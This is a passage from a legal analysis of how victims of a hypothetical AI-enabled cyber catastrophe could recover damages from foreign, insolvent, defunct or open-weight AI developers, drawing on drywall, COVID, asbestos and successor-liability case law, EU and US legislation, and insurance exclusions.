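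These decisions show that enforcement is possible, but they involved private commercial disputes over modest sums. A Chinese court can refuse to enforce an American judgment if the American court lacked jurisdiction, if the defendant did not receive proper notice, or if enforcement would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. It can also refuse to enforce damages that greatly exceed the actual loss. A court in Beijing would have an obvious reason to invoke the public interest if a judgment threatened to bankrupt a leading Chinese AI company. Victims would have the best chance if they served the company through the treaty and claimed only compensation for proven losses.

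### Ten years to collect from a drywall maker

American builders imported large quantities of Chinese drywall in the mid-2000s, when a housing boom and hurricane repairs had made American drywall scarce. Some of it gave off sulfur gases that corroded wiring and air conditioners. In 2009, the federal courts sent the resulting lawsuits to Judge Eldon Fallon in New Orleans. The two main groups of manufacturers responded to the lawsuits very differently.

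Knauf, a German group with a Chinese subsidiary that had made some of the drywall, took part in the litigation. It began repairing houses under a pilot program in 2010. In December 2011 it agreed to a wider settlement, reported at the time to be worth $800 million to $1 billion.

Taishan Gypsum, a Chinese manufacturer, did not respond at first. In 2010, Fallon entered a default judgment of about $2.6 million for seven Virginia families. Taishan then appeared and argued that American courts had no jurisdiction over it. An appeals court rejected that argument in 2014, finding that Taishan had deliberately done business with customers in the states concerned. That July, Taishan failed to attend a hearing about its assets. Fallon held it in contempt and ordered it to pay a $40,000 penalty and $15,000 in legal fees. He also barred Taishan and its affiliates from doing business in the United States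 until it took part in the case, and threatened to take a quarter of their annual profits if they disobeyed.

Taishan returned in 2015 and paid the families' judgment. The following year, Fallon dismissed the state-owned group at the top of Taishan's corporate structure because it had sovereign immunity. In 2019, Taishan and two related companies agreed to pay $248 million to settle most of the remaining claims.

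In the meantime, some builders, including Lennar, repaired houses at their own expense. The Florida supplier Banner and its insurers agreed in 2011 to pay about $55 million. Many homeowners paid for repairs themselves or lived with the damage. Knauf's settlement covered only Knauf's drywall, so it did not pay for damage from Taishan's.

The contempt order seems to have worked because Taishan's affiliates had American business to lose. A laboratory that earns money from American subscribers would face similar pressure. A ban on doing business in the United States would have little effect on a laboratory that earns nothing there, and people could still use its weights.

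### Missouri's $24 billion judgment

The largest recent default judgments against Chinese defendants concern COVID-19. Missouri sued the Chinese government and eight other defendants in April 2020. A federal judge dismissed the whole case on immunity grounds, but an appeals court revived the claim that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment, because hoarding was commercial activity. None of the defendants contested that claim at trial. On March 7, 2025, Judge Stephen Limbaugh entered judgment for more than $24 billion. An expert had estimated that the state would lose over $8 billion in tax revenue by 2051, and the judge tripled that figure under antitrust law. AP's *Missouri seeks federal help in pressing China for $25 billion* (2025) gives the interest rate as 3.91 percent, which adds close to $1 billion a year.

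Missouri has said that it will seize Chinese-owned assets, including farmland. Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) explains why this will probably fail. Immunity from seizure is broader than immunity from suit. Missouri can take only property that the defendants own, which excludes land belonging to other Chinese companies. If the owner is the Chinese state, the property must also have been used for the commercial activity behind the claim, which here is hoarding protective equipment. Mississippi, which won a similar judgment for more than $25 billion in November 2025, has the same problem. Its lawyers pointed to $768.6 billion in Chinese-held U.S. Treasury securities, but those seem unlikely to have been used for the hoarding.

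Missouri also appears to have had trouble with service. In November 2025, it asked the State Department to deliver the judgment to six of the nine defendants. It left out the Communist Party, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, all of which it had originally served by email. The blog suggests that Missouri may have been tacitly admitting that service by email was invalid.

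The defendants have since begun to contest the judgment. On August 31, 2026, Hubei province and the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked the Missouri court to vacate it, according to *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026) in The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government. They argued that the court had no jurisdiction over them and that the judgment interfered with foreign affairs. Missouri's attorney general replied that the challenge came too late.

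In November, a court in Wuhan formally accepted a defamation suit against Missouri and three of its current and former attorneys general. The plaintiffs, who include the city government and the virology institute, want an apology and 356.44 billion yuan, or about $53 billion (The Straits Times, *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri*, 2026). That is more than twice Missouri's judgment. Missouri appears to have collected nothing so far. Legal experts quoted in Hancock's *China’s lawsuit makes Missouri’s $25 billion COVID judgment even harder to collect* (2025) think the suit makes Missouri less likely to collect and could expose American assets to retaliation.

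A private laboratory would have no sovereign immunity, so victims could seize any American property it owned. In that respect, the drywall cases are a better guide than Missouri's. But Missouri's case shows that a huge default judgment can be worth very little and that a Chinese defendant can contest it years later.

### A local agent, or a deployer who stands in

A legislature could avoid much of this by requiring someone inside the country to answer for a foreign developer. The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senators Durbin and Hawley in September 2025, would do this. In mid-2026, the tracking site BillTrack50 still listed the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee as the last action. A contents list from Senator Blackburn's office shows matching headings in a broader bill.

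Under section 401, a foreign developer would have to appoint an agent for service before making an AI system available in the United States. The agent would have to be a permanent resident of the United States and accept the role in writing, and the attorney general would keep a public register of agents. Victims could then serve the agent instead of serving the developer abroad under the Hague Convention. However, the bill does not make the agent liable for damages or require the developer to keep money or insurance in the country. It also does not state that appointing an agent means accepting jurisdiction. But because the bill would create a federal claim, Rule 4(k)(2) would let a court consider the developer's contacts with the whole country.

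Section 302 would do more to cover a missing developer's share. If the developer is not a party because it is outside the court's jurisdiction, is insolvent or cannot be made to answer for some other reason, the court could hold the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates the system, for themselves or for others. In the earlier $100 example, suppose B had deployed C's model and C was outside the court's jurisdiction. B could owe C's $20 as well as its own $30. B could then seek reimbursement from C, but it would face the same difficulties the victims would have faced.

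The two provisions do not fit together well. Suppose a wealthy Chinese laboratory appoints an agent, and the victims bring the laboratory into the case. If the court has jurisdiction over the laboratory, it must dismiss a deployer that requests dismissal and was not at fault, unless the laboratory is insolvent or otherwise unable to pay. The bill does not mention a laboratory that can pay but keeps its money in China and refuses. Read literally, it would release the solvent American deployer and leave the victims with a judgment to enforce in China. The drafters could fix this by keeping the deployer in the case until the laboratory pays or posts security.

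The bill leaves a larger gap when people can download a model's weights. If an attacker runs Kimi on a private machine, the attacker is the deployer, so the person liable in the laboratory's place is a criminal whom the victims may never identify. The agent rule would also do little. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an unregistered developer from deploying its product in the United States, but the bill provides no fine for failing to register. An injunction against a laboratory in Beijing would not remove copies that Americans had already downloaded, and the bill does not require websites to stop hosting the weights.

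### The European Union's chain of local payers

The European Union has gone further by enacting *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes companies liable for defective products without proof of fault and expressly treats software as a product. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, an injured person can also claim from the importer or from a representative in the Union whom the manufacturer has authorized in writing to act for it. If neither exists, a company that stores and dispatches the product can be liable. Distributors and some online marketplaces are liable if they fail, within a month of a request, to identify their own supplier or a responsible company in the Union.

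Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so those within reach would have to cover the share of an unreachable Chinese laboratory. A company that paid could seek contribution under national law, but it could not reduce what it owed the victims by blaming a third party, such as the attacker. Unlike the American agent, an authorized representative under the directive is itself liable for damages, so if a foreign developer appoints one, victims can collect from the representative as well as serve legal papers on it.

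The directive also makes a claim easier to prove when the defendant controls the evidence. If the victims have a plausible case and the defendant withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The defendant can rebut the presumption, but a laboratory that ignored the case would lose the chance to do so.

The chain of payers is most useful to claimants when a European business sells the Chinese model or builds something with it. A company that integrates Kimi into its own product becomes the manufacturer of that product and is also liable for defects in the model. Anyone who substantially modifies a model and supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer.

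When a user downloads weights straight from a Chinese laboratory, there may be no one between them to hold liable. The user is not an importer, because an importer places a foreign product on the European market and a person who downloads a file for private use has not supplied it to anyone. The rule on storage and dispatch companies refers to warehousing and packaging, so it does not easily cover a website that hosts files. An authorized representative could be held liable instead. The EU's separate AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint one, but it exempts open-source models unless they pose what the act calls systemic risk. The most capable open-weight models could fall outside that exemption, and the representative might then be the only local party to collect from.

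The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". Its recitals say that posting such software on an open repository does not count as putting it on the market unless the posting is commercial. A hobbyist's model would be exempt. Moonshot's position is less clear, because it gives away weights but also sells access to its models. The directive covers products that companies supply free of charge in the course of business, so a court could reasonably treat the free release as promotion for the paid service. A company that builds a commercial product on exempt software is still liable for the software's defects, and it cannot use the directive to recover damages from the software's maker.

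The directive would also not cover much of the damage from a worm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, professional data and purely financial loss. A family could claim for destroyed photographs and a ruined home computer, but a hospital or a factory would have to rely on national law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, October 2026) reported renewed calls for AI liability legislation after the withdrawal of a separate proposed directive on the subject.

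The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. A model released commercially in Europe by that date stays under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A later, substantially modified version counts as a new product. Member states also have to write the new directive into national law. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and twelve others had drafts.

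The directive permits, but does not require, member states to compensate victims through a national scheme if no one is liable, or if every liable company is insolvent or has ceased to exist. The scheme should preferably not use public money. This provision does not mention a solvent laboratory that is liable but refuses to pay, which is the situation that victims of a Chinese developer are most likely to face.

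## Collecting from insolvent and defunct developers

A developer in San Francisco with no money can leave as much of an award unpaid as one in Beijing that is beyond the reach of U.S. courts. What victims can still recover depends on why the developer can't pay. It may have dissolved years before the harm, been bankrupted by the catastrophe, or be a healthy business whose assets are far smaller than the award.

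### A startup that closes before the harm appears

Suppose a startup publishes a model's weights in 2026, runs out of money and dissolves in 2027. In 2031, someone uses a copy of the model to write a worm. The victims first have to find out where the startup was incorporated, because that state's law determines how long they can sue it. Many American startups incorporate in Delaware, wherever their offices are. Section 278 of Delaware's corporation law normally gives claimants three years from dissolution, so a claim in 2031 would be too late.

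California sets no fixed deadline for suing a dissolved California company, although suits against its former shareholders must begin within four years of dissolution. But in *Greb v. Diamond International* (2013), the state's Supreme Court refused to extend the open-ended rule to companies incorporated elsewhere. The Grebs lost their California asbestos claim against a Delaware company because they had sued more than three years after it dissolved. A dissolved Delaware startup would have the same defense even if it had done all its work in San Francisco.

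Delaware requires a dissolving company to provide for claims that, based on the facts it knows, are likely to arise within ten years. A startup whose own tests showed that its model could write computer worms would struggle to argue that a claim over one was unforeseeable. If it paid its remaining money to shareholders instead of providing for such claims, victims who sue in time may be able to recover some of it, but each shareholder owes at most the smaller of its proportionate share of the claim and the amount it received. An investor that held 10 percent of the stock and received $3 million would owe at most $3 million on a $40 million claim, even though a tenth of the claim is $4 million. The rule doesn't help victims of the many failed startups that have nothing to distribute.

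Victims can sometimes collect from a dissolved company's old insurance. In *Anderson v. Krafft-Murphy* (2013), Delaware's Supreme Court held that a dissolved plastering contractor's unused liability policies were still its property, and that a court could appoint a receiver after the three-year wind-up period so that asbestos victims could pursue the coverage. Those policies covered injuries that occurred while they were in force, but the worm of 2031 would strike after the startup's policies had ended. Technology companies also tend to rely on errors and omissions insurance, which usually covers only claims made during the policy period, so the startup would have had to buy an extension before it closed.

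### A developer that the catastrophe bankrupts

When a developer files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay halts nearly all lawsuits against it. Victims must file their claims with the bankruptcy court by a deadline, and the judge can estimate the value of claims that would take too long to try. The stay does not normally protect the other developers, so victims can keep suing them.

Tort victims rank low among a bankrupt developer's creditors. Secured lenders come first, up to the value of their collateral, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy, some wages and most taxes. Victims then share what is left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors, all receiving the same fraction of what they are owed. Congress has given priority to people injured by drunk drivers, but not to tort victims in general.

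In the hypothetical that opened the discussion of judgment-proof companies, a developer with $5 billion in assets owed half of a $20 billion loss. Suppose it also has some fairly ordinary debts:

| Creditor | Owed | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Secured lenders | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Bankruptcy costs, wages and taxes | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Victims | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
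| Suppliers and other unsecured creditors | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Shareholders | | $0 |

The victims collect 25 cents on the dollar, which leaves $7.5 billion unpaid. A simple comparison of assets with the award would suggest a shortfall of only $5 billion.

AI developers also have an unusual kind of debt in their commitments to buy computing power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. If a bankrupt developer abandons such contracts, its suppliers can claim damages that rank equally with the victims' claims. The suppliers must subtract whatever they can earn by reselling the capacity, which might be nearly the full contract price while computing is scarce, but much less after a catastrophe that frightened customers away from AI. If the suppliers and other unsecured creditors in the table were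 owed $20 billion instead of $2 billion, the victims would receive only $1 billion.

Bankruptcy also weakens a solvent developer's right to contribution. The court disallows a contribution claim while it is contingent, generally until the solvent developer has paid the victims. A developer that pays can take over the victims' claim against the bankrupt developer, but it normally has to wait until the victims have recovered in full. In the earlier $100 example, if C's bankruptcy estate pays 25 cents on the dollar, it eventually covers $5 of C's $20 share, leaving $15 missing. A legislature that adopts reallocation should therefore specify whether courts should reallocate the $20 at once and refund the $5 later, or wait years for the bankruptcy to finish.

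### A solvent developer that is too small

A developer that is paying its bills may still have only $50 million to put toward a $1 billion share of the liability. Outside bankruptcy, creditors generally collect in the order they win judgments and seize property, so a few early victims could take everything. Other creditors can prevent this by forcing the company into bankruptcy, where those with similar claims share equally. Forcing a bankruptcy usually takes three creditors whose claims are not in genuine dispute, and victims still waiting for trial would probably not qualify.

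Victims may be unable to collect from an insolvent developer's parent company, even a wealthy one, because shareholders do not ordinarily owe a company's debts. Courts make exceptions for abuses such as mixing the two companies' money, often when the parent has also left the subsidiary badly underfunded. The victims may have a better claim against the parent for its own conduct, for example if the parent's executives decided to release the model without safeguards.

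Trout (2024) observes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that, in practice, a company is liable only for what it can pay, whatever the law provides. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic could pay half of a $20 billion loss thirteen times over, but could not pay half of a $500 billion loss. A small fraction of either sum would bankrupt most startups.

### Insurance and the new AI exclusions

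Insurance could cover part of the unpaid damages in all three situations. Under a standard American liability policy, the insurer remains bound if the policyholder goes bankrupt, so victims can still collect up to the policy limit. But since January 2026, insurers have had standard forms for excluding generative AI from this coverage.

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts policy wording that insurers across the United States use. Its *Exclusion* (2025), a form for products liability policies, removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. The form defines generative AI to include any machine-learning model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code. For a company that sells language models, this excludes harm from its main product. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions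 for Generative AI Exposures*, an insurance agents' guide, describes two companion forms. CG 40 47 makes the same exclusion in general liability policies and adds personal and advertising injury, such as defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. All three forms are optional, so a lawyer has to read the developer's policy to see whether it includes one.

The exclusion would probably make no difference for a worm that only erased files, because the standard general liability policy covers damage to tangible property and specifies that electronic data is not tangible. But the policy could otherwise cover damage from a worm that wrecked industrial equipment or shut down hospital machines, and in those cases the exclusion would remove a substantial source of compensation.

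Lost data and interrupted business fall more under errors and omissions insurance. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for those policies and for directors and officers policies. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, the exclusion applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". It therefore applies even if a stranger used the model, which matters for developers of open-weight models. DAC Beachcroft's *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), a law firm's presentation for the London insurance market, sets out the same clause.

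Specialist insurers have started to sell AI cover, but not always to developers. Testudo, a new insurer, planned to insure businesses that use other companies' generative AI. It declined to insure developers for the time being, saying that their errors and omissions policies already covered them. A developer whose policy contains Berkley's exclusion could therefore receive no payment from either insurer.

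Nobody yet knows how common AI exclusions are. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026), Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, reported that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the standard forms. She expected insurers to adopt the exclusions rapidly, but thought some would charge extra for AI risks instead. There was still no leading court decision on what the exclusions mean. Testudo's co-founder, who has a commercial interest because he sells alternative coverage, predicted that 95 percent of insurers would adopt them immediately.

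Even full insurance cover would run out in a large catastrophe. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that any single insurer, and even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so the warning is not a forecast. But *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance had already failed to cover all of the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is small compared with the damage from a $20 billion worm.

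### When another company takes over the business

If the developer's own money and insurance are gone, victims will look for a company that took over its business. A buyer that merges with the developer inherits its debts. A buyer of all its shares owns a company that still owes them. But a buyer that purchases only the assets, such as the models, computers and brand, normally leaves the debts behind. Lawyers call the exceptions successor liability, and there are traditionally four. The buyer must pay if:

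- it expressly or impliedly agreed to take on the liabilities;
- the deal was really a merger;
- the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller;
- the parties made the deal to escape the seller's debts fraudulently.

The Supreme Court of California's *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977) added a fifth exception for defective products. Herbert Ray fell from a ladder in a university laundry room in March 1969. Alad, which made the ladder, had sold its factory, name and customer list for cash the previous July and then dissolved. The buyer kept making the same ladders under the same name with the same workers, and did not tell customers that anything had changed.

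None of the four traditional exceptions applied. The buyer had paid a fair price in cash, the two companies had no owners or managers in common, and nobody alleged fraud. Alad had been entitled to distribute its money to shareholders when it closed, because Ray had not yet been injured. The court nevertheless held the buyer liable, for three reasons. Its purchase had helped to destroy Ray's remedy against the original maker. It knew enough to estimate the risk from old ladders and could spread the cost among customers for new ones. And it was profiting from the original maker's reputation, which had always come with responsibility for defects.

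Courts have applied this product-line rule narrowly. Stanley (1998), a lawyer writing for Reed Smith's clients, counted only two decisions in more than twenty years in which a California court had used it to hold a successor liable. *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc* (1999) confined it to strict products liability, so victims could not use it if they could sue only for negligence, perhaps because a court regarded an AI model as a service. Most states have not adopted the rule, and New York's highest court rejected it in 2006.

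Washington did adopt it, and in *George v. Parke-Davis* had to decide how far it reached. A company called Haack may have made the DES that George's mother took. Lemmon Pharmacal bought Haack in 1963 and stopped making DES within about a year, if it ever made any. In 1972, Hollin bought most of Lemmon's working assets and took the Lemmon name. Hollin sold other drugs but never made DES.

The Washington Supreme Court held that Hollin was not liable under the product-line rule, because the buyer of a business must continue the same type of product, not merely stay in the same industry. Customers for DES might fairly pay a little extra to cover the injuries it caused, but customers for unrelated drugs should not. The judges acknowledged that George might have nobody else to sue, but said they did not impose liability on manufacturers solely because they could pay. They confirmed that a plaintiff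 could still use the four traditional exceptions. If none applied, Haack's sales would be treated like those of any other defunct maker.

For AI, much would depend on what counts as the same product. A company that bought a startup's model and kept selling it under the old name would resemble the buyer in *Ray*. If it withdrew the model on the day of the purchase and used the staff to build medical software, it would resemble Hollin. The case is harder if the buyer retires version 3 and sells a newly trained version 4 under the same brand. The brand and customers carry over, as they did with Alad's ladders, but the new model may share none of the old one's parameters. A court that cared about the buyer's ability to spread the cost would probably find that continuity enough. A court that cared about knowledge of the old product's risks would ask whether the buyer had received the test results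 and training records.

Buying from a bankrupt developer is safer still for the buyer. A bankruptcy judge can approve a sale "free and clear" of earlier claims, which leaves victims with a portion of the price but usually no claim against the buyer. General Motors sold its business this way in 2009, but a federal appeals court held in 2016 that the sale order could not block claims over faulty ignition switches from owners who had not received proper notice, even though GM had known or should have known about the defect. A developer that hid a dangerous test result before selling its models could expose the buyer to the same argument.

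### Hiring the staff and licensing the models

Large technology companies can obtain much of a startup's value without buying it. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's three co-founders and most of its roughly 70 staff. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a nonexclusive license to its models. Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi, appointed a new chief executive and turned to business customers. In August 2024, Google rehired Character.AI's two founders, along with about 30 of its roughly 130 employees, and took a nonexclusive license to its technology. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion. Character.AI continued to run its chatbot service.

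Both deals fit the successor liability exceptions poorly. The product-line rule would almost certainly not apply, because neither startup dissolved and each kept its best-known product. Washington's test requires the buyer to acquire substantially all of the seller's assets and leave little more than a corporate shell. A nonexclusive license lets the licensee use a model, but the startup still owns it.

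The argument that the deals were really mergers is a little stronger. In September 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team, together with the license, was a merger it could review, though it found no threat to competition. But competition regulators look at whether a business has come under new control. American courts deciding whether a buyer takes on a seller's debts look more at whether the seller's owners became owners of the buyer and whether the seller disappeared, and Microsoft reportedly paid in cash while Inflection survived.

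Victims might do better by tracing the payments. *Ray* describes a buyer as a mere continuation of the seller when it gave no adequate payment that was available to the seller's unsecured creditors, or when the two companies shared an officer, director or shareholder. Reid Hoffman, another Inflection co-founder, sat on both companies' boards, but later California decisions have generally required evidence of inadequate payment as well. Much of the money in both deals reportedly went to the startups' investors. If such a payment left a startup with unreasonably little for its liabilities, creditors would usually have four years to ask a court to take the money back from the investors. The large company would not have to contribute to that recovery.

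The most important contract terms are not public. They could include a promise by Microsoft or Google to pay certain claims, which would satisfy the first traditional exception or give the startup a right to reimbursement. It is also unknown how much each startup kept in reserve for lawsuits and what its insurance excludes.

One lawsuit shows another way to reach the larger company. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and she sued the startup, its founders and Google. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case, including claims that Google had supplied a component of the product and had aided Character.AI's wrongdoing. Neither claim depends on successor liability. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. Victims of a catastrophe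 could similarly try to prove that the large company helped to build or release the model. If it became involved only afterward, they could collect only what the startup still had.

### England's insolvent employers

Asbestos litigation offers the longest record of what happens when many of the companies responsible for a harm run out of money. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, can take decades to appear, and doctors cannot tell which exposure led to it. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let victims sue any employer that had wrongfully and materially increased their risk.

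In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords had to decide who should bear an insolvent employer's share of damages. Vernon Barker had been exposed to asbestos while working for two companies and later as a self-employed plasterer. One company was insolvent and had no traceable insurer. By four to one, the Lords held that the other, by then called Corus, owed damages only in proportion to its contribution to the risk, so Barker's widow would bear the insolvent company's share. As in *Hymowitz*, each company's liability depended on the risk it had created.

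Parliament reversed the result in *Barker* within three months. Section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006 makes each responsible employer jointly and severally liable for mesothelioma and lets it claim contribution from the others. The section also applies to earlier cases, and victims who had accepted reduced payments after *Barker* could ask for more. Ministers argued that under *Barker*, dying people would have to trace every former employer and insurer before they could be paid in full.

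The Act covers only mesothelioma, so the rule in *Barker* still applies to other diseases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the family of a man who had died of lung cancer sued six former employers that together accounted for 35.2 percent of his asbestos exposure. The family received £61,600, the same percentage of the full damages of £175,000.

This is good evidence that a legislature may find several liability intolerable once identifiable people start losing money under it, but weaker evidence that the same solution would work for AI. British employers have had to carry liability insurance since 1972, so in many cases Parliament was moving the loss to an insurer. AI developers are under no such general obligation, and some of their insurers are withdrawing. A law that made the remaining developers cover a $7.5 billion gap could bankrupt one of them and leave another share unpaid.

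### The American asbestos bankruptcies

That sequence has already occurred in the United States. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), a RAND Corporation study, counted at least 73 such bankruptcies by mid-2004. As the main producers went bankrupt, plaintiffs' lawyers pursued companies with weaker ties to asbestos. The number of companies sued rose from about 300 by the early 1980s to at least 8,400 by 2002, in nearly every American industry. By the late 1990s, companies other than the traditional asbestos manufacturers were paying about 60 percent of the costs.

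Bankruptcy was only one cause. The number of claims also grew enormously, and lawyers would have looked for new defendants anyway. But RAND's researchers considered the bankruptcies an important reason. Under joint and several liability, a company with 2 percent of the responsibility becomes worth suing when those with the other 98 percent stop paying.

Many of the bankrupt companies set up trusts to pay present and future victims, under a section of the bankruptcy code that Congress wrote for asbestos. A second RAND study, from 2010, found that the median trust paid 25 percent of the value it assigned to a claim, and that one paid as little as 1.1 percent. The code has no equivalent section for AI, so a bankrupt developer would find it harder to provide for people whom copies of its model might injure later.

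Bankruptcies also changed the evidence about who was responsible. Garlock, which made gaskets containing asbestos, had been a minor defendant until the big insulation makers went bankrupt in the early 2000s. It then filed for bankruptcy itself. In 2014, Judge George Hodges examined 15 cases that Garlock had settled and found that in every one, the plaintiffs or their lawyers had withheld evidence of exposure to other companies' products. On average, these plaintiffs had disclosed about two exposures to bankrupt companies' products during their lawsuits and later filed claims with about 19 such companies' trusts. Hodges estimated Garlock's liability at $125 million, while the claimants' experts had estimated it at $1 billion or more.

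Fifteen cases are not a representative sample, and AI victims would have less opportunity to do this, since most would be suing over one event that everybody was investigating. But they would have the same motive to play down the role of a bankrupt developer, which would be another absent defendant, with its engineers laid off and its servers sold.

The companies that replaced the insulation makers as defendants had often made or used products that merely contained asbestos. After an AI catastrophe, their counterparts would be the businesses that deployed the model, the cloud companies that hosted it and the websites that distributed its weights.

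## Anonymous modifiers of open-weight models

Suppose an American company publishes the weights of a model trained to refuse requests for malicious code. Someone using a pseudonym trains the refusals away and posts the altered copy. A stranger downloads that copy and uses it to write a worm. Investigators trace the worm to the altered model, and from there to the company that released the original, but they never identify the modifier or the attacker.

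A jury might assign 20 percent of the responsibility to the releaser, 30 percent to the modifier and 50 percent to the attacker, when only the releaser can be made to pay. The modifier and the attacker exploited a danger that the releaser may have had a duty to prevent, whereas a bankrupt competitor would have created a danger of its own. A court could therefore hold the releaser liable for the whole award, leaving no share missing. It could instead hold that the others' conduct relieves the releaser of liability, or treat them as nonparties with percentages of their own. On a $100 loss, the releaser would owe the victims $100, nothing or, under several liability, $20.

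### Crimes that a releaser should have foreseen

An intervening cause is an act by someone else that comes between a defendant's conduct and the injury. It is called a superseding cause if it relieves the defendant of liability. Courts used to treat most deliberate crimes as superseding, but under the modern approach that depends on why the defendant's conduct was wrongful. The Restatement's version, discussed in Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Under a related section, conduct can be careless because it gives someone else an opportunity to do wrong.

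Suppose the company released the weights knowing that its model could write worms and that people could easily remove the refusals. If the release was careless for that reason, the modifier's work does not end the company's liability for a worm, because a worm is exactly the kind of harm that made the release careless. If the company's only mistake was to leave private medical records in the training data, the worm's victims would lose, because that mistake had nothing to do with the worm. The company would also have a good argument against liability if the modifier had taught the model a dangerous skill that the original lacked and that nobody expected it to acquire.

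Someone else's crime does not necessarily relieve a defendant of strict liability either. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a store of explosives near Anchorage to hide their theft. Alaska's Supreme Court held that the companies responsible for the explosives were still liable, without proof of fault, because it was not extraordinary for thieves to destroy the evidence.

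### Two percent or 68 percent

A developer that remains liable for releasing a model may still owe very little, because juries in many states can divide fault between the developer's carelessness and the attacker's crime. Two juries that divided fault this way reached almost opposite results.

In 2005, Joseph Pryor robbed and murdered James Santelli in his room at an Indianapolis motel. The owner, Abu Rahmatullah, had hired Pryor as a maintenance man without looking into his criminal history, and Pryor had walked off the job two days later with a working master key card. Robbers had struck the motel four times in less than four years. The jury put 97 percent of the fault on Pryor, 2 percent on the owner and 1 percent on Santelli. The damages were $2.07 million, so the owner owed Santelli's estate $41,400. The trial judge thought the jury had badly misjudged the percentages and ordered a new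 trial on them. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld that order in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013).

Also in 2005, a New York jury considered the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, in which terrorists left a van full of explosives in the public garage under the towers. The jury put 68 percent of the fault on the Port Authority, the public agency that owned the complex, and 32 percent on the bombers. Reardon and McGarry, two New York lawyers, called the split "rather startling".

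The appeals court in *Nash v. Port Authority* (2008) upheld the verdict as well justified. According to the opinion, security experts had warned the agency years earlier that someone could easily drive a car bomb into the garage. Senior managers rejected every precaution they recommended, partly to keep the parking revenue, although the changes would have affected only 400 of about 2,000 spaces. The judges contrasted this with the case of a subway clerk who fell asleep while an attacker beat a passenger. In that case, an appeals court had set aside a verdict that blamed the transit agency more than the attacker.

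New York's highest court later held, in another victim's case, that the Port Authority was immune as a government body. A trial judge vacated the *Nash* judgment for that reason in 2012, which led to further appeals. A private developer would not have this immunity, so the reasoning about fault is still relevant.

A releaser's percentage could similarly depend on what its own staff had told it. If a laboratory's safety team warned that strangers could easily remove the safeguards, and its executives published the weights anyway, the laboratory would look much like the Port Authority. Under several liability for a $20 billion loss, a releaser would owe $400 million at 2 percent and $13.6 billion at 68 percent, and the victims would lose the rest.

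### Paying the criminal's share

Section 14 of the Restatement's volume on apportionment makes the exact split much less important. It applies to someone who is liable for failing to protect another person from "the specific risk of an intentional tort", such as an assault. The jury still assigns percentages, but the careless defendant owes the intentional wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Under this rule, the motel owner would have owed Santelli's estate $2,049,300, everything except the 1 percent assigned to Santelli.

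Bublick (2008) notes in *Upside Down* that the Restatement recommends this rule for all five of its tracks, including the one for several liability. Bublick argues that blame is not a fixed quantity, so a worse criminal does not make a careless property owner any less careless. If an owner fails to take precautions against bombs, a bombing is the reason to hold it liable, so it would be perverse to let the bombing reduce what it owes. Under the rule, the criminal still faces prison and can still owe the victims full damages.

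The Tennessee Supreme Court's *Limbaugh v. Coffee Medical Center* (2001) applied the principle to a nursing home. Louise Ray, a nursing assistant, assaulted a 90-year-old resident with Alzheimer's disease. Eighteen days earlier, Ray had injured a visitor's hand, and the home kept her on duty. The trial judge ordered the home to pay $40,000 and Ray to pay $25,000. The state Supreme Court, citing a draft of the Restatement, held each of them liable for the full damages.

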